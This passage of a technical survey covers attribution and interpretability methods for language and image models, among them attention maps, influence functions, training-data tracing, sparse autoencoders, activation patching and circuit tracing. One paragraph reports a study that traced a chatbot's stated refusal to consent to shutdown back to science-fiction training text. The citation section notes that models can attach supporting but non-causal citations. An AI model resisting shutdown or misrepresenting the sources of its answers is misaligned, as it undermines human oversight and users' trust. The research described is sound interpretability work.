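Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, designed a method for these models. The user names some concepts, such as "car", "snow" and "tree". The method adds a vector for each one and passes it through the same layers as the prompt. The concept vectors draw information from the picture and from each other, but the picture and the prompt ignore them, so the image stays the same. In each layer, the method compares the attention output o_x at every position in the picture with the outputs o_c of the concepts:

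map = softmax(o_x · o_cᵀ)

It then averages the maps over several layers. Helbling and colleagues measured the overlap with hand-labelled objects.

| Method | Generator | Photographs of one main object | Photographs with several kinds of object |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAAM | Stable Diffusion XL | 64.6% | 11.0% |
| Raw attention | Flux | 59.9% | 27.0% |
| ConceptAttention | Flux | 71.0% | 51.4% |

These were real photographs. The researchers added noise to them and ran them through the generator, so the scores show how well the method finds objects in pictures the model did not create. A more basic limit is that ConceptAttention can show where the model represents trees but can't trace them to a word in the prompt, because the concept vectors can't affect the picture and a user can ask for "tree" when the prompt never mentioned one. Its source is therefore the model's internal computation, although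 its heat maps look just like DAAM's.

### SMILE for generators seen only from outside

None of these heat maps is available for a commercial generator that returns only a finished picture. Dehghani (2025), in *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, extends an earlier method, SMILE (Statistical Model-agnostic Interpretability with Local Explanations), to such cases. Like LIME, it changes the input many times and fits a simple model. For "a red car on a snowy road", it would drop different words, generate an output for each shortened prompt and measure how far those outputs lie from the original ones. It uses the Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to reshape one distribution into another. The fit minimises

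Σⱼ wⱼ (Δⱼ − θ₀ − θ·zⱼ)²

where Δⱼ is the change in the output, zⱼ records which words remained, and wⱼ is larger for prompts closer to the original. The coefficients θ are the scores for the words.

Dehghani applied the procedure to language models, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5, and to models that edit a picture on instruction. For the instruction "Transform the weather to make it snowing", edits produced snowy scenes with the word "snowing" but not without it. This is evidence that the word caused the snow, and a heat map over the finished picture doesn't provide such evidence. But Δ measures only how much the output changed, so a word could score highly because it altered the light, the camera angle or the car. The target is therefore the whole picture unless the user replaces the distance with a measure of one feature.

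### The dispute over attention

The title of Jain and Wallace's 2019 paper, *Attention is not Explanation*, gave one side of this dispute its slogan. In *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, Kancharla (2026) summarises the objection that attention doesn't always agree with other measures of importance and that researchers can sometimes change it with little effect on the prediction.

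The second half of the objection is weaker than it sounds, because showing that a chatbot could have used another document doesn't show that it did. Suppose documents A and B both give the year, and a researcher shifts the chatbot's attention from A to B. The answer stays "1932", but the chatbot may still have copied the year from A in the original run.

There is also a mechanical reason to expect attention to be informative. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) points out that attention weights multiply the information that passes from one position to another. The contribution of a region R to the attention output at position t is

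Σ_h Σ_{i in R} A_{t,i} · xᵢ · W_V · W_O

summed over heads h, where A is the attention weight, xᵢ the vector at position i, and W_V and W_O are learned matrices. A large weight lets more through. But the product can still be small if the vector it multiplies is small, and later layers can amplify the result or cancel it out.

Kancharla's own experiment adds little. On a small model that classifies reviews as positive or negative, attention rollout often highlighted punctuation and a special token at the start, while integrated gradients highlighted words such as "wonderful". Kancharla judged the results by eye. Preferring "wonderful" on that basis favors plausible explanations, but the model could be gathering information at the special token.

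Experiments that intervene in image generators are more informative. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, blocked the positions that received the most attention in Stable Diffusion 3, choosing them separately for each head and denoising step. Over 553 prompts, blocking the top position in one layer had essentially no effect on the measured match between pictures and prompts. But it changed the pictures about six times as much as blocking the same number of random positions. So the most-attended positions help explain why the generator drew a particular picture, but not why the picture fits the prompt.

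Those positions may not hold meaningful words. Wu and Summa didn't identify them, and Li and colleagues found that attention in the diffusion models they studied concentrates where the text tokens meet the image tokens and at the corners of the picture. The result counts against ranking words by how much attention they receive, but it doesn't refute DAAM's map for "red", which compares places in the picture for a single word.

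A single attention head can strongly affect the output. *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that removing one head's attention to words for spatial relations cut the share of correctly arranged pictures from 67% to 33%, while removing the same attention from other heads had a negligible effect. Averaging attention over all heads would largely hide this head's effect.

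An attention map that covers the right object exactly may still not show what caused the output. *Where To Look?* (2026) measured how strongly each patch of a photograph affected the match between image and text in CLIP. Across 100 samples, a patch's effect correlated at only 0.06 with its overlap with the object in question. CLIP is not a generator, but the result casts doubt on the overlap scores that researchers use to test DAAM and its successors. Attention maps are best used to suggest which word or head to remove, since removing it provides evidence of its effect.

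### Citations that a chatbot writes itself

Many chatbots attach citations to their answers. If the bridge answer ends with a link to document A, the link looks like an attribution whose source is a supplied document. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that such a link could be corroborative, meaning it points to a passage that supports the statement, or contributive, meaning it points to a passage that caused the model to make the statement.

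| | Document A affected the year | Document A did not affect the year |
|---|---|---|
| Document A gives 1932 | The citation is right in both senses | A reader can verify the year, but the chatbot knew it from training |
| Document A gives another year | The chatbot misread the document | The citation is wrong in both senses |

The top right cell is deceptive because a reader who follows the link finds support for exactly what the chatbot said. ContextCite would still give document A a score near zero, a result its designers admit users may find unintuitive. In the bottom left cell, a search for supporting passages finds nothing, whereas ContextCite would identify the passage that the chatbot misread.

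Evaluators normally check whether cited passages support the statements they are attached to. If eight of a chatbot's ten citations do, its citation accuracy is 80%. Even a score of 100% would not show whether any of those passages influenced the answer. Rewarding a model for supported citations during training can widen the gap between support and influence, because the model is also rewarded for finding a good passage for something it has already written. Schneider lists a model trained to cite evidence under "optimisation", because developers changed its training objective. In the classification used here, its source is the supplied documents, because the citations credit them.

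A citation also usually follows the statement it supports, so it can't have influenced the year, even though its timing is during generation. Editing document A would test the citation, as it would any other claim that the year came from that document.

Support and cause are most useful when checked together. Cohen-Wang and colleagues took answers by Llama-3-8B, found the sentences in the supplied text that had most influenced each one, and asked the same model whether those sentences justified the answer. The model's judgements separated correct answers from incorrect ones substantially better when it saw only those sentences than when it saw the whole text. If the passage that produced "1932" is about the bridge's first toll booth, a reader has good reason to doubt the date.

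## Training data as source

When the prompt contained neither document, the chatbot still answered "1932" about a quarter of the time. Something in its training made that year likely, and a researcher can ask which training examples did so. A researcher can also ask which of the millions of photographs in the training data led the image generator to draw this red car. Researchers give three kinds of answer, which readers often confuse.

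| Kind of answer | What it claims | Example for "1932" | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal influence | Without this example, the output would have been less likely | Training without a certain page lowers the probability of "1932" | Retrain without the page |
| Similarity | The example resembles the output | A page describes the opening of another bridge | Compare the words, or vectors that represent the texts |
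| Verbatim match | The example contains the same string of words | A page contains "opened in 1932" | Search the training text |

Only causal influence directly identifies the training data an output came from. Similarity and verbatim matches can suggest where to look, but a model may have learned nothing from a page that matches its output perfectly.

Even causal influence depends on the change a researcher has in mind. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, point out that removing a document, giving it more weight and replacing the whole data mixture are different changes, so an estimate for one doesn't apply to another. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that rewriting the responses in examples with high influence scores changed a model's behaviour much more than deleting those examples or giving them extra weight.

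### The influence function

Retraining a large model once for every training example takes too much computation, so researchers estimate the result. The influence function estimates how an output changes when one example counts slightly more in training. Hampel described it in statistics in 1974, and Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) derives it roughly as follows.

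1. Training looks for weights θ that minimise J(θ), the average loss over N examples. The loss L of a text is the negative logarithm of its probability. At the minimum, the gradient is zero: ∇J(θ) = 0.
2. Give one example z a small extra weight ε. The minimum moves to θ(ε), where ∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.
3. Differentiate this equation with respect to ε at ε = 0. The result is H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z) = 0. Here H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of J, which measures how sharply the average loss curves in each direction.
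4. Solve for the shift in the weights: dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z).
5. Let L(q) be the loss for the output in question, here "1932". By the chain rule it changes at the rate −∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z). The log-probability of "1932" changes at the opposite rate:

influence(z) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A positive score means that extra weight on z makes "1932" more likely. Adding a second copy of z corresponds to ε = 1/N, and deleting it corresponds to ε = −1/N.

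Suppose a model has two parameters. The curvature is 1 along the first and 4 along the second, so H = diag(1, 4). The query gradient ∇L(q) is (2, 4).

| Training example | Its gradient | Plain dot product | With curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 / 1 = 2 |
| Page 2 | (0, 1) | 4 | 4 / 4 = 1 |

The plain dot product ranks page 2 first, but the influence function ranks page 1 first. The rest of the training data constrains the second parameter four times as strongly as the first, so page 2 can't move it far. With 1,000 training examples, a second copy of page 1 would raise the log-probability of "1932" by about 0.002, and a second copy of page 2 would raise it by about 0.001.

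The derivation assumes that training reached a single, well-defined minimum, but the training of large networks doesn't reach one. Some directions may have no curvature, in which case H has no inverse. Grosse and colleagues therefore replace H with an approximation whose curvature is never negative and add a constant λ, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. In the two-parameter case, the scores become 2 / (1 + λ) and 4 / (4 + λ), and page 2 again scores higher once λ exceeds 2. Grosse and colleagues set λ to a tenth of the average curvature in each layer, which here would be 0.25, and page 1 would still score higher. The ranking therefore depends on λ, which the researcher chooses.

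### Influence in large language models

The full curvature matrix of a model with 52 billion parameters would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and builds that layer's matrix from two much smaller ones. This let them apply influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest models in earlier applications were image models with 300 million parameters.

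One of their queries was a chatbot's reply that it did not consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages only shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". For the model with 52 billion parameters, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a crew tells the computer Hal that they have to leave. The researchers also found that a passage had almost no influence if its key phrases came in the opposite order from those in the query. A page that read "In 1932 the city opened the bridge" might score close to zero for "The bridge opened in 1932."

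Single passages had little effect on the replies. A score of 1 means that one more copy of a passage would multiply the probability of the whole reply by about 2.7. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight plotted queries had a passage that scored above 1.

These results describe pretraining only, and models smaller than the one that wrote the replies. They may help explain how a chatbot became able to produce a reply, but not why the fine-tuned chatbot produced that reply rather than another. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extends the method to fine-tuned models. Grosse and colleagues checked their scores against a substitute for retraining, the effect of adjusting the finished model to an example while penalising changes to its weights and its other outputs. EK-FAC matched this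 substitute better than plain dot products did, but whether the substitute matches real training remained open.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched all 365 million passages in the pretraining set for an 8-billion-parameter model. Their method, TrackStar, compresses each gradient to about 65,000 numbers, corrects for curvature and scales all gradients to the same length, so that long passages with large gradients don't dominate. They compared it with BM25, which is a standard keyword search, and with Gecko, which compares texts using vectors that represent their meaning.

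| Method | Facts for which the top ten passages include one that states the fact | Average change in the fact's probability after one more training step on a top-ten passage |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |

Keyword search was better at finding passages that state a fact, while TrackStar was better at finding passages that move the model towards the fact when it trains on them. Some of these passages support the fact only indirectly. For a question about a man's native language, TrackStar's top passage stated that he was born in Amsterdam. The last column favours TrackStar somewhat, because a training step moves the weights along the passage's gradient, which is close to what TrackStar scores. The column also shows the effect of further training on a finished model, which may differ from the passage's effect during the original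 training.

### Checking influence by retraining

The standard retraining test is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. A researcher removes a random part of the training data, retrains the model and records the loss on the query, then repeats this with many other random parts. The attribution method predicts each loss by adding up its scores for the examples concerned. LDS is the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses, so 1 means the method ranks the retrained models in exactly the right order and 0 means it does no better than chance.

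Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, do not assume that training reaches a minimum. They fix the model's starting weights and the order of the data, then differentiate backward through every training step. This gives the exact effect of a tiny change in each example's weight. When they fine-tuned the language model Gemma-2B and dropped a random 1% of the data, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.97, while EK-FAC and another gradient method, TRAK, did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions got worse as they dropped more data. Each query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) handles many queries at once to reduce this.

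Fixing the randomness in training also changes what a method estimates, much as fixing the seed does for a single picture. MAGIC estimates how this particular model would have turned out with different training data, whereas most earlier methods estimate how a newly trained model would behave on average.

The exact derivative is much less useful for training from scratch. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained small models on web text and arithmetic. Over a full run of about 30,500 steps, the numbers grew until 45% of the scores overflowed. After the researchers limited this growth, LDS was only 0.17 to 0.22, compared with 0.86 to 0.99 over windows of 100 steps. But a ranking that was accurate for one run had almost no correlation (at most 0.09) with the ranking of the same blocks of text in a run with another seed, batch size or optimiser. So an explanation such as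 "This page taught the model the date" may be true of only one training run, even if other runs use identical data.

Methods also disagree. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned language models. Rankings from gradients and rankings from text similarity had almost nothing in common. The study didn't retrain the models without the top-ranked documents, so it can't show which rankings were right. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark of practical tasks such as filtering toxic data, found that no method was best on every task and that simple baselines were sometimes good enough. Readers of a list of "influential" training examples should therefore ask whether anyone has tested the method by retraining, on a similar model and over a similar length of training.

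### OLMoTrace and verbatim matches

OLMoTrace, from the Allen Institute for AI, searches for exact matches instead of estimating influence. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built it for the institute's OLMo models, whose training data is public. It covers 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens and takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical response. It works in five steps:

1. Find every longest stretch of the response that occurs word for word in the training data. An alphabetically sorted index of the data makes each lookup fast.
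2. Keep the stretches that are long or contain rare words, about one for every 20 tokens of the response.
3. Fetch up to ten documents for each stretch, at random if there are more.
4. Merge overlapping stretches, and merge excerpts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with BM25 by how well they fit the prompt and response.

For the bridge answer, OLMoTrace might highlight "bridge opened in 1932" and show a page about a different bridge, which would neither support the answer nor explain it. Liu and colleagues warn users not to interpret the documents as causes of the output or as evidence for it. In one of their examples, OLMo solves a competition problem, and the line calculating that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10 appears word for word in the training data. The model may have memorised that line or learned the formula from thousands of other exercises.

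A missing match proves little either, since the chatbot could have learned the year from a differently worded sentence such as "traffic first crossed the bridge in 1932". *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables in copied code breaks long matches into short fragments that many files share, so the true source no longer ranks first. The merging in step 4 can also mislead users, because a merged highlight may never occur as a whole in the training data (*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, 2026).

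Matches may also fall in the wrong part of a response. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on a model's moral judgements and found 86% of the copied tokens in the intermediate reasoning and only about 1% in the decision. The decision is presumably much shorter than the reasoning, which would explain some of the difference. Still, someone who wants to know why the model reached its decision gets hardly any matches for it.

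### Attribution for diffusion models

Gradient methods for pictures compare the gradient of the loss on the generated picture with the gradient of the loss on each training picture. TRAK compresses these gradients by random projection, corrects for curvature and averages the scores over several trained models. The difficulty is that a diffusion model doesn't have one loss for a picture x. It has one for every noise level t:

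L(x) = average over t and ε of ‖ε − ε_θ(√ᾱₜ · x + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε, t)‖²

Here ε_θ is the network's estimate of the noise ε, and ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t rises and more noise covers the picture. Each noise level has its own gradient, and different training pictures may matter at different levels. Suppose a photograph of a snowy road scores 4 at a high noise level, where the layout is determined, and 0 at a low one, while a close-up of red paint scores 0 at the high level and 4 at the low one. Averaging gives both a score of 2, but a method that uses only the high level would miss the paint. The average is also imprecise unless the researcher samples many levels, and each requires another pass through the network. The formula also adds fresh noise to the finished picture, so it doesn't use the unfinished images that the generator produced along the way.

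Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, reverse the procedure. They make the model forget the generated picture and then check which training pictures it has forgotten along with it. Each update is

θ ← θ + (α / N) · F⁻¹ ∇L(generated picture)

where α sets the step size and F, the Fisher information, approximates the curvature of the training loss. Dividing by F protects what the model knows about unrelated pictures. The score of a training picture is the rise in its loss after the update.

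For small steps, this is nearly the same as the influence function. With F = diag(1, 4) and a gradient of (2, 4), the weights move in the direction (2, 1), so the losses of training examples with gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1) rise in the ratio 2 to 1. The researcher needs only one round of forgetting for all the training pictures, but still has to measure the loss on each one. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to text by training the model both away from and towards a generated passage.

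Wang and colleagues tested several methods on a model trained on 118,287 captioned photographs. For each of 110 generated pictures, they removed the photographs that a method ranked highest and retrained the model from scratch. They then measured how much the loss on the picture rose, and how far the new model's picture differed from the original given the same prompt and starting noise. That comparison makes sense because diffusion models trained separately on the same data tend to draw similar pictures from the same noise. With 4,000 photographs removed, they found:

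| How the method chose the photographs | Rise in loss (thousandths) | Difference in pixels (hundredths) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| DINO: visual similarity | 8.1 | 5.9 |
| TRAK: gradients over many noise levels | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| JourneyTRAK: gradients at one noise level | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| D-TRAK: gradients of a modified loss | 9.6 | 7.8 |
| Unlearning the generated picture | 9.8 | 6.1 |

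Unlearning and D-TRAK are nearly tied on the loss measure, and D-TRAK is clearly ahead on the pixel measure, although its designers can't explain why changing the loss helps so much. Visual similarity beat TRAK on both measures. So the distinction between influence and similarity concerns what a method is claimed to measure. A method claimed to measure influence can be worse at finding influential pictures than a simple search for similar-looking ones.

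Another test, LDS, takes less compute. To apply it to diffusion models, *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) trains 64 models on random halves of the data and uses the same models for every query. Wang and colleagues rejected LDS because it assumes that the scores of separate pictures add up, which isn't true of unlearning or similarity.

Retraining a commercial-sized image generator many times is too expensive, so for larger models Wang and colleagues used versions of Stable Diffusion that had received extra training on one or a few known pictures. They checked whether each method could find those pictures among 100,000 others. Unlearning did about as well as the best similarity methods when the known pictures showed an object, and much better when they showed an artist's style. This is a useful check, but a picture used in this extra training is easier to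 trace than one among millions of training pictures.

All these tests target the whole picture. In one example, Wang and colleagues also unlearned only the area around a motorcycle or a stop sign, and got different training pictures for each. Someone could do the same for the red car, but the selected area would still mix its colour with its shape.

### A fact stated in thousands of documents

Suppose 3,000 training pages give 1932 as the year the bridge opened. Removing any one of them lowers the log-probability of "1932" by only 0.00001, because the model still learns the year from the other 2,999. These individual effects add up to 0.03, but removing all 3,000 pages lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.05, a fall of 2.89 in log-probability. As with two documents that repeat the year, the pages together explain the answer even though no single page makes a noticeable difference. If the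 pages are interchangeable, each has a Shapley value of only about 0.001.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, observed the effect with only five near-copies. They fine-tuned a language model 1,000 times, each time on a random half of 1,500 questions and answers. Including a record lowered the model's loss on it by an average of 1.41 if the record was unique, but by only 0.50 if it had near-copies. Yet the model reproduced the records with near-copies far more closely, with an average similarity to the original answer of 0.36, compared with 0.07 for unique records. Someone who looked only at each record's own influence would have wrongly concluded that the model had memorised the repeated records less.

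Adding up influence scores therefore underestimates the effect of removing all copies of repeated material and overestimates the benefit of adding more. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a correction for each pair of examples, which is large when both push the model in the same direction. For identical copies, the plain sum grows in proportion to the number of copies, while the total correction grows with the square of that number. On small classifiers, the corrected sum predicted the results of retraining substantially better than the plain sum. However, the method still extrapolates from the finished model, and removing 3,000 pages may change the model too much for the extrapolation to be accurate.

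Very common facts cause another problem for gradients. Chang and colleagues found that a smaller share of TrackStar's top passages stated the fact when it was mentioned at least 10,000 times. This was partly due to faulty test questions, but they also suspect that the model learned these facts so early that the gradients had almost vanished by the end of training. OLMoTrace would find the 3,000 pages if they shared a phrase, but it would show ten of them at random, and a user might take those ten for the origin of the answer.

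Training data is still the right source for this answer, but the explanation has to name a group of examples instead of a page. Groups also give more stable results. In the arithmetic experiments by Lee and colleagues, rankings of single blocks didn't carry over to other runs, but the kinds of data the model was most sensitive to did. When the researchers removed all the worked examples partway through training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of data at random. The worked examples used the same format as the test, so the model may have needed them for the format as well as the arithmetic.

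The same experiment for the bridge would mean retraining the model without every page that gives the year. The researcher would first have to find all of those pages, including any that give the year indirectly by saying the bridge opened "four years before the 1936 flood".

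## The model's internal computation as source

Researchers study how the finished model gets from a prompt to "1932" by examining its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. Even retraining the chatbot without those pages would not show this. In a transformer, each position has a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer updates this vector by adding the output of attention, then the output of a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately.

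An explanation based on activations may include a claim that the network contains some information, that an activation splits into particular concepts, or that a component caused the output. Each kind of claim needs different evidence.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from a model's activations. A linear probe has the form

p(y | h) = softmax(Wh + b)

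where h is the activation vector and y the property. Suppose a researcher collects the chatbot's activations at "opened in" for thousands of prompts about bridges and labels each one with the century of the opening. If the probe then predicts the century for new prompts, the activations contain that information.

The chatbot may still not use the information the probe finds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. The probe may also have learned the answers itself. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes the standard check, introduced by Hewitt and Liang, of training the same probe on random labels. If the probe scores 95% on the real centuries and 90% when each bridge is assigned a random century, most of its success comes from memorising bridges. A low score doesn't show that the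 information is absent, because it may be in another layer or in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

To test whether a model uses what a probe finds, researchers can remove it. With a probe direction w of length 1, they replace h with

h′ = h − (w · h) w

and repeat with new probes until none succeeds. According to *Probing Classifiers* (2021), high probe accuracy did not necessarily mean that removal would do much damage to the model's performance. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap when it tested whether models encode which broader category a concept belongs to. In two Llama models, the directions it found were fairly good both at decoding the category and at changing the model's word predictions. In Qwen3 14B, they often decoded it reasonably well but had only a weak effect on predictions.

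### Sparse autoencoders

A researcher has to decide what a probe should look for. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a list of candidate concepts from the activations alone. It relies on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each one a direction and using only a few at a time. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the usual equations:

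f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder turns the activation x into a much longer list f, in which σ leaves most entries at zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

where S penalises lists with too many or too large entries. Each entry of f is called a feature, a different sense of the word from a feature of an output such as the car's colour. At "opened in", the result might be

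x ≈ 4.0 · d(bridge) + 2.5 · d(year comes next) + 0.8 · d(history)

where each d is a column of W_dec. Researchers name the features by reading texts that activate them.

This is a readable description of an activation, but the autoencoder is a second, separately trained model, unlike the concept module built into Steerling-8B. The autoencoder misses part of x, and an active feature may have no effect on the output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) also cites tests in which autoencoders did not consistently outperform simpler probes.

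### How much depends on the autoencoder

Leask and colleagues trained autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 features on one layer of GPT-2 and inserted features from larger ones into smaller ones. Some insertions improved the reconstruction by adding information the smaller autoencoder lacked, while others made it worse by duplicating features it already had. When the researchers trained an autoencoder on another autoencoder's features, a feature for Einstein split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

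The penalty S helps explain why larger autoencoders learn such compounds. A small autoencoder may represent a red car with two features, "red" and "car". A larger one has room for a "red car" feature, which is sparser. The two autoencoders then give different accounts of the car's colour from the same activation, and the larger one's account is not a better description of the generator just because of its size.

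The features an autoencoder learns also depend on the random seed used in training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of an autoencoder's 131,000 features reappeared when they retrained it with a different seed. They recommend treating features as a useful way to divide up activations rather than as a list of what the model "truly" uses.

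In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. In their more realistic setting, where some features were much rarer than others, four types of autoencoder each explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered 7–9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. On real language models, they compared trained autoencoders with versions whose directions or activation patterns they had kept at or near random values.

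| Test | Trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability, scored automatically | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

One of the partly random versions kept each direction at a cosine of at least 0.8 to its random start, which still lets training give a direction of length 1 a perpendicular component of length up to 0.6. The near-tie is therefore compatible with training learning something, but it does show that good scores on these tests can't establish that the features are the model's own.

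To study how features vary with the random seed, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. On average, a feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time, but most features appeared in either nearly every run or almost none. Removing stable features hurt GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which mostly responded to patterns such as word fragments and punctuation. The unstable features covered similar regions of the activation space in each run, so the autoencoders seem to have divided the same region along different axes. *Position* (2025) recommends varying the sparsity setting and measuring how consistent the features are.

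These replies answer the objection about seeds better than the one about size. A large autoencoder might learn a feature for "red car" in every run, and that feature would be stable without being a basic unit of the generator. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing the autoencoder size that suits the task, which is sensible as long as researchers report the size along with the features.

### Activation patching

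Patching changes an activation and measures what happens to the output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, define it as overwriting activations in one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with prompts about the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. For the bridge, it would take three runs:

1. Run the chatbot with document A as written and save its activations. Suppose the logit of "1932" exceeds that of "1923" by 4.
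2. Change the year in the document to 1923 and run it again. The difference is now −4.
3. Repeat the second run, but insert the saved activation at one layer and position. Suppose the difference rises to 2.

The patch restored 6 of the 8 points, or 75%. This is causal evidence that the activation carries much of what distinguishes the two years in this context. It doesn't show that this activation is necessary, since another one might have the same effect.

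A site can hold relevant information even if patching it alone changes nothing. Suppose two attention heads copy the year, and the output changes only if both carry 1932. Patching both heads changes the output, but patching either one alone has no effect. *PatchLens* therefore goes too far in concluding that if a patch changes nothing, the relevant information was elsewhere. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates how much patching one site at a time can miss in an idealised case, where the joint effect is a cubic polynomial and the connections between sites are linear. With two sites, x and y, the polynomial has ten terms, and this method can't detect the three that involve both sites (xy, x²y and xy²), which are 30% of the total. With five sites, the share rises to 71.4%.

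### From Dallas to Austin

Circuit tracing tries to map the whole route from prompt to output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the version that Anthropic uses. It replaces the model's MLPs with a transcoder. As *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains, an autoencoder learns to reconstruct activations, whereas a transcoder learns to imitate what an MLP does to its input. In Anthropic's cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

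ŷₗ = Σ W_dec(k → l) · aₖ, summed over layers k ≤ l

where aₖ holds the active features of layer k and ŷₗ approximates the MLP output at layer l.

For a given prompt, the method keeps the attention weights and normalisation factors fixed at their original values and adds the transcoder's errors as separate terms. The result reproduces the original output exactly, and features now affect each other linearly, so the contribution of a source s to a target t is

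A(s → t) = aₛ · w(s → t)

where aₛ is how active the source is and w is the strength of the connection. If a "Texas" feature has activation 3 and a weight of 0.5 to "say Austin", it contributes 1.5. An attribution graph draws these contributions as arrows between prompt tokens, features, error terms and possible outputs. A program then prunes the weak parts.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, using 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model had first worked out the state or just memorised the link between the two cities.

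1. They computed the graph and grouped features with related meanings under names such as "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".
2. They followed the arrows. "Dallas" activated "Texas", the word "capital" activated "say a capital", and the two paths met at "say Austin". A more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" also contributed.
3. In the original model, they pushed the "Dallas" features to negative values. "Texas" became less active, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model produced other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made it produce something other than a capital.
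4. They replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento".

The replacement is the best evidence for the intermediate step, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce Sacramento. Some of the other agreement between the graph and the experiment is automatic. The intervention holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer must match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the output.

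The same method suggested that the model sometimes chooses a rhyme before writing the line. Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break. When the researchers inserted features for a chosen word in 25 poems, the line ended with that word 70% of the time. They found such planning features in only about half the poems they studied.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and that the published examples are successes. The Dallas example is therefore good evidence that this model can reason in two steps, but not that it usually does.

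In broader tests by Ameisen and colleagues, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. But differences between the transcoder-based model and the original grew over later layers. For a smaller 18-layer model, the transcoder-based version without error corrections chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which excluded prompts that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it.

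Fixing the attention weights creates a more serious gap. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model copied the letter "B" but not how it had identified B as the right answer. Likewise, in a graph for the bridge answer, an arrow from "1932" in document A to "say 1932" would show that the chatbot copied the year, but not why it attended to that year rather than another date on the page.

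Feature names can also be wrong. For addition, the researchers could check every pair of two-digit numbers, and they found that a feature they had interpreted as one for sums ending in 5 was for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9. Names such as "history" are harder to check.

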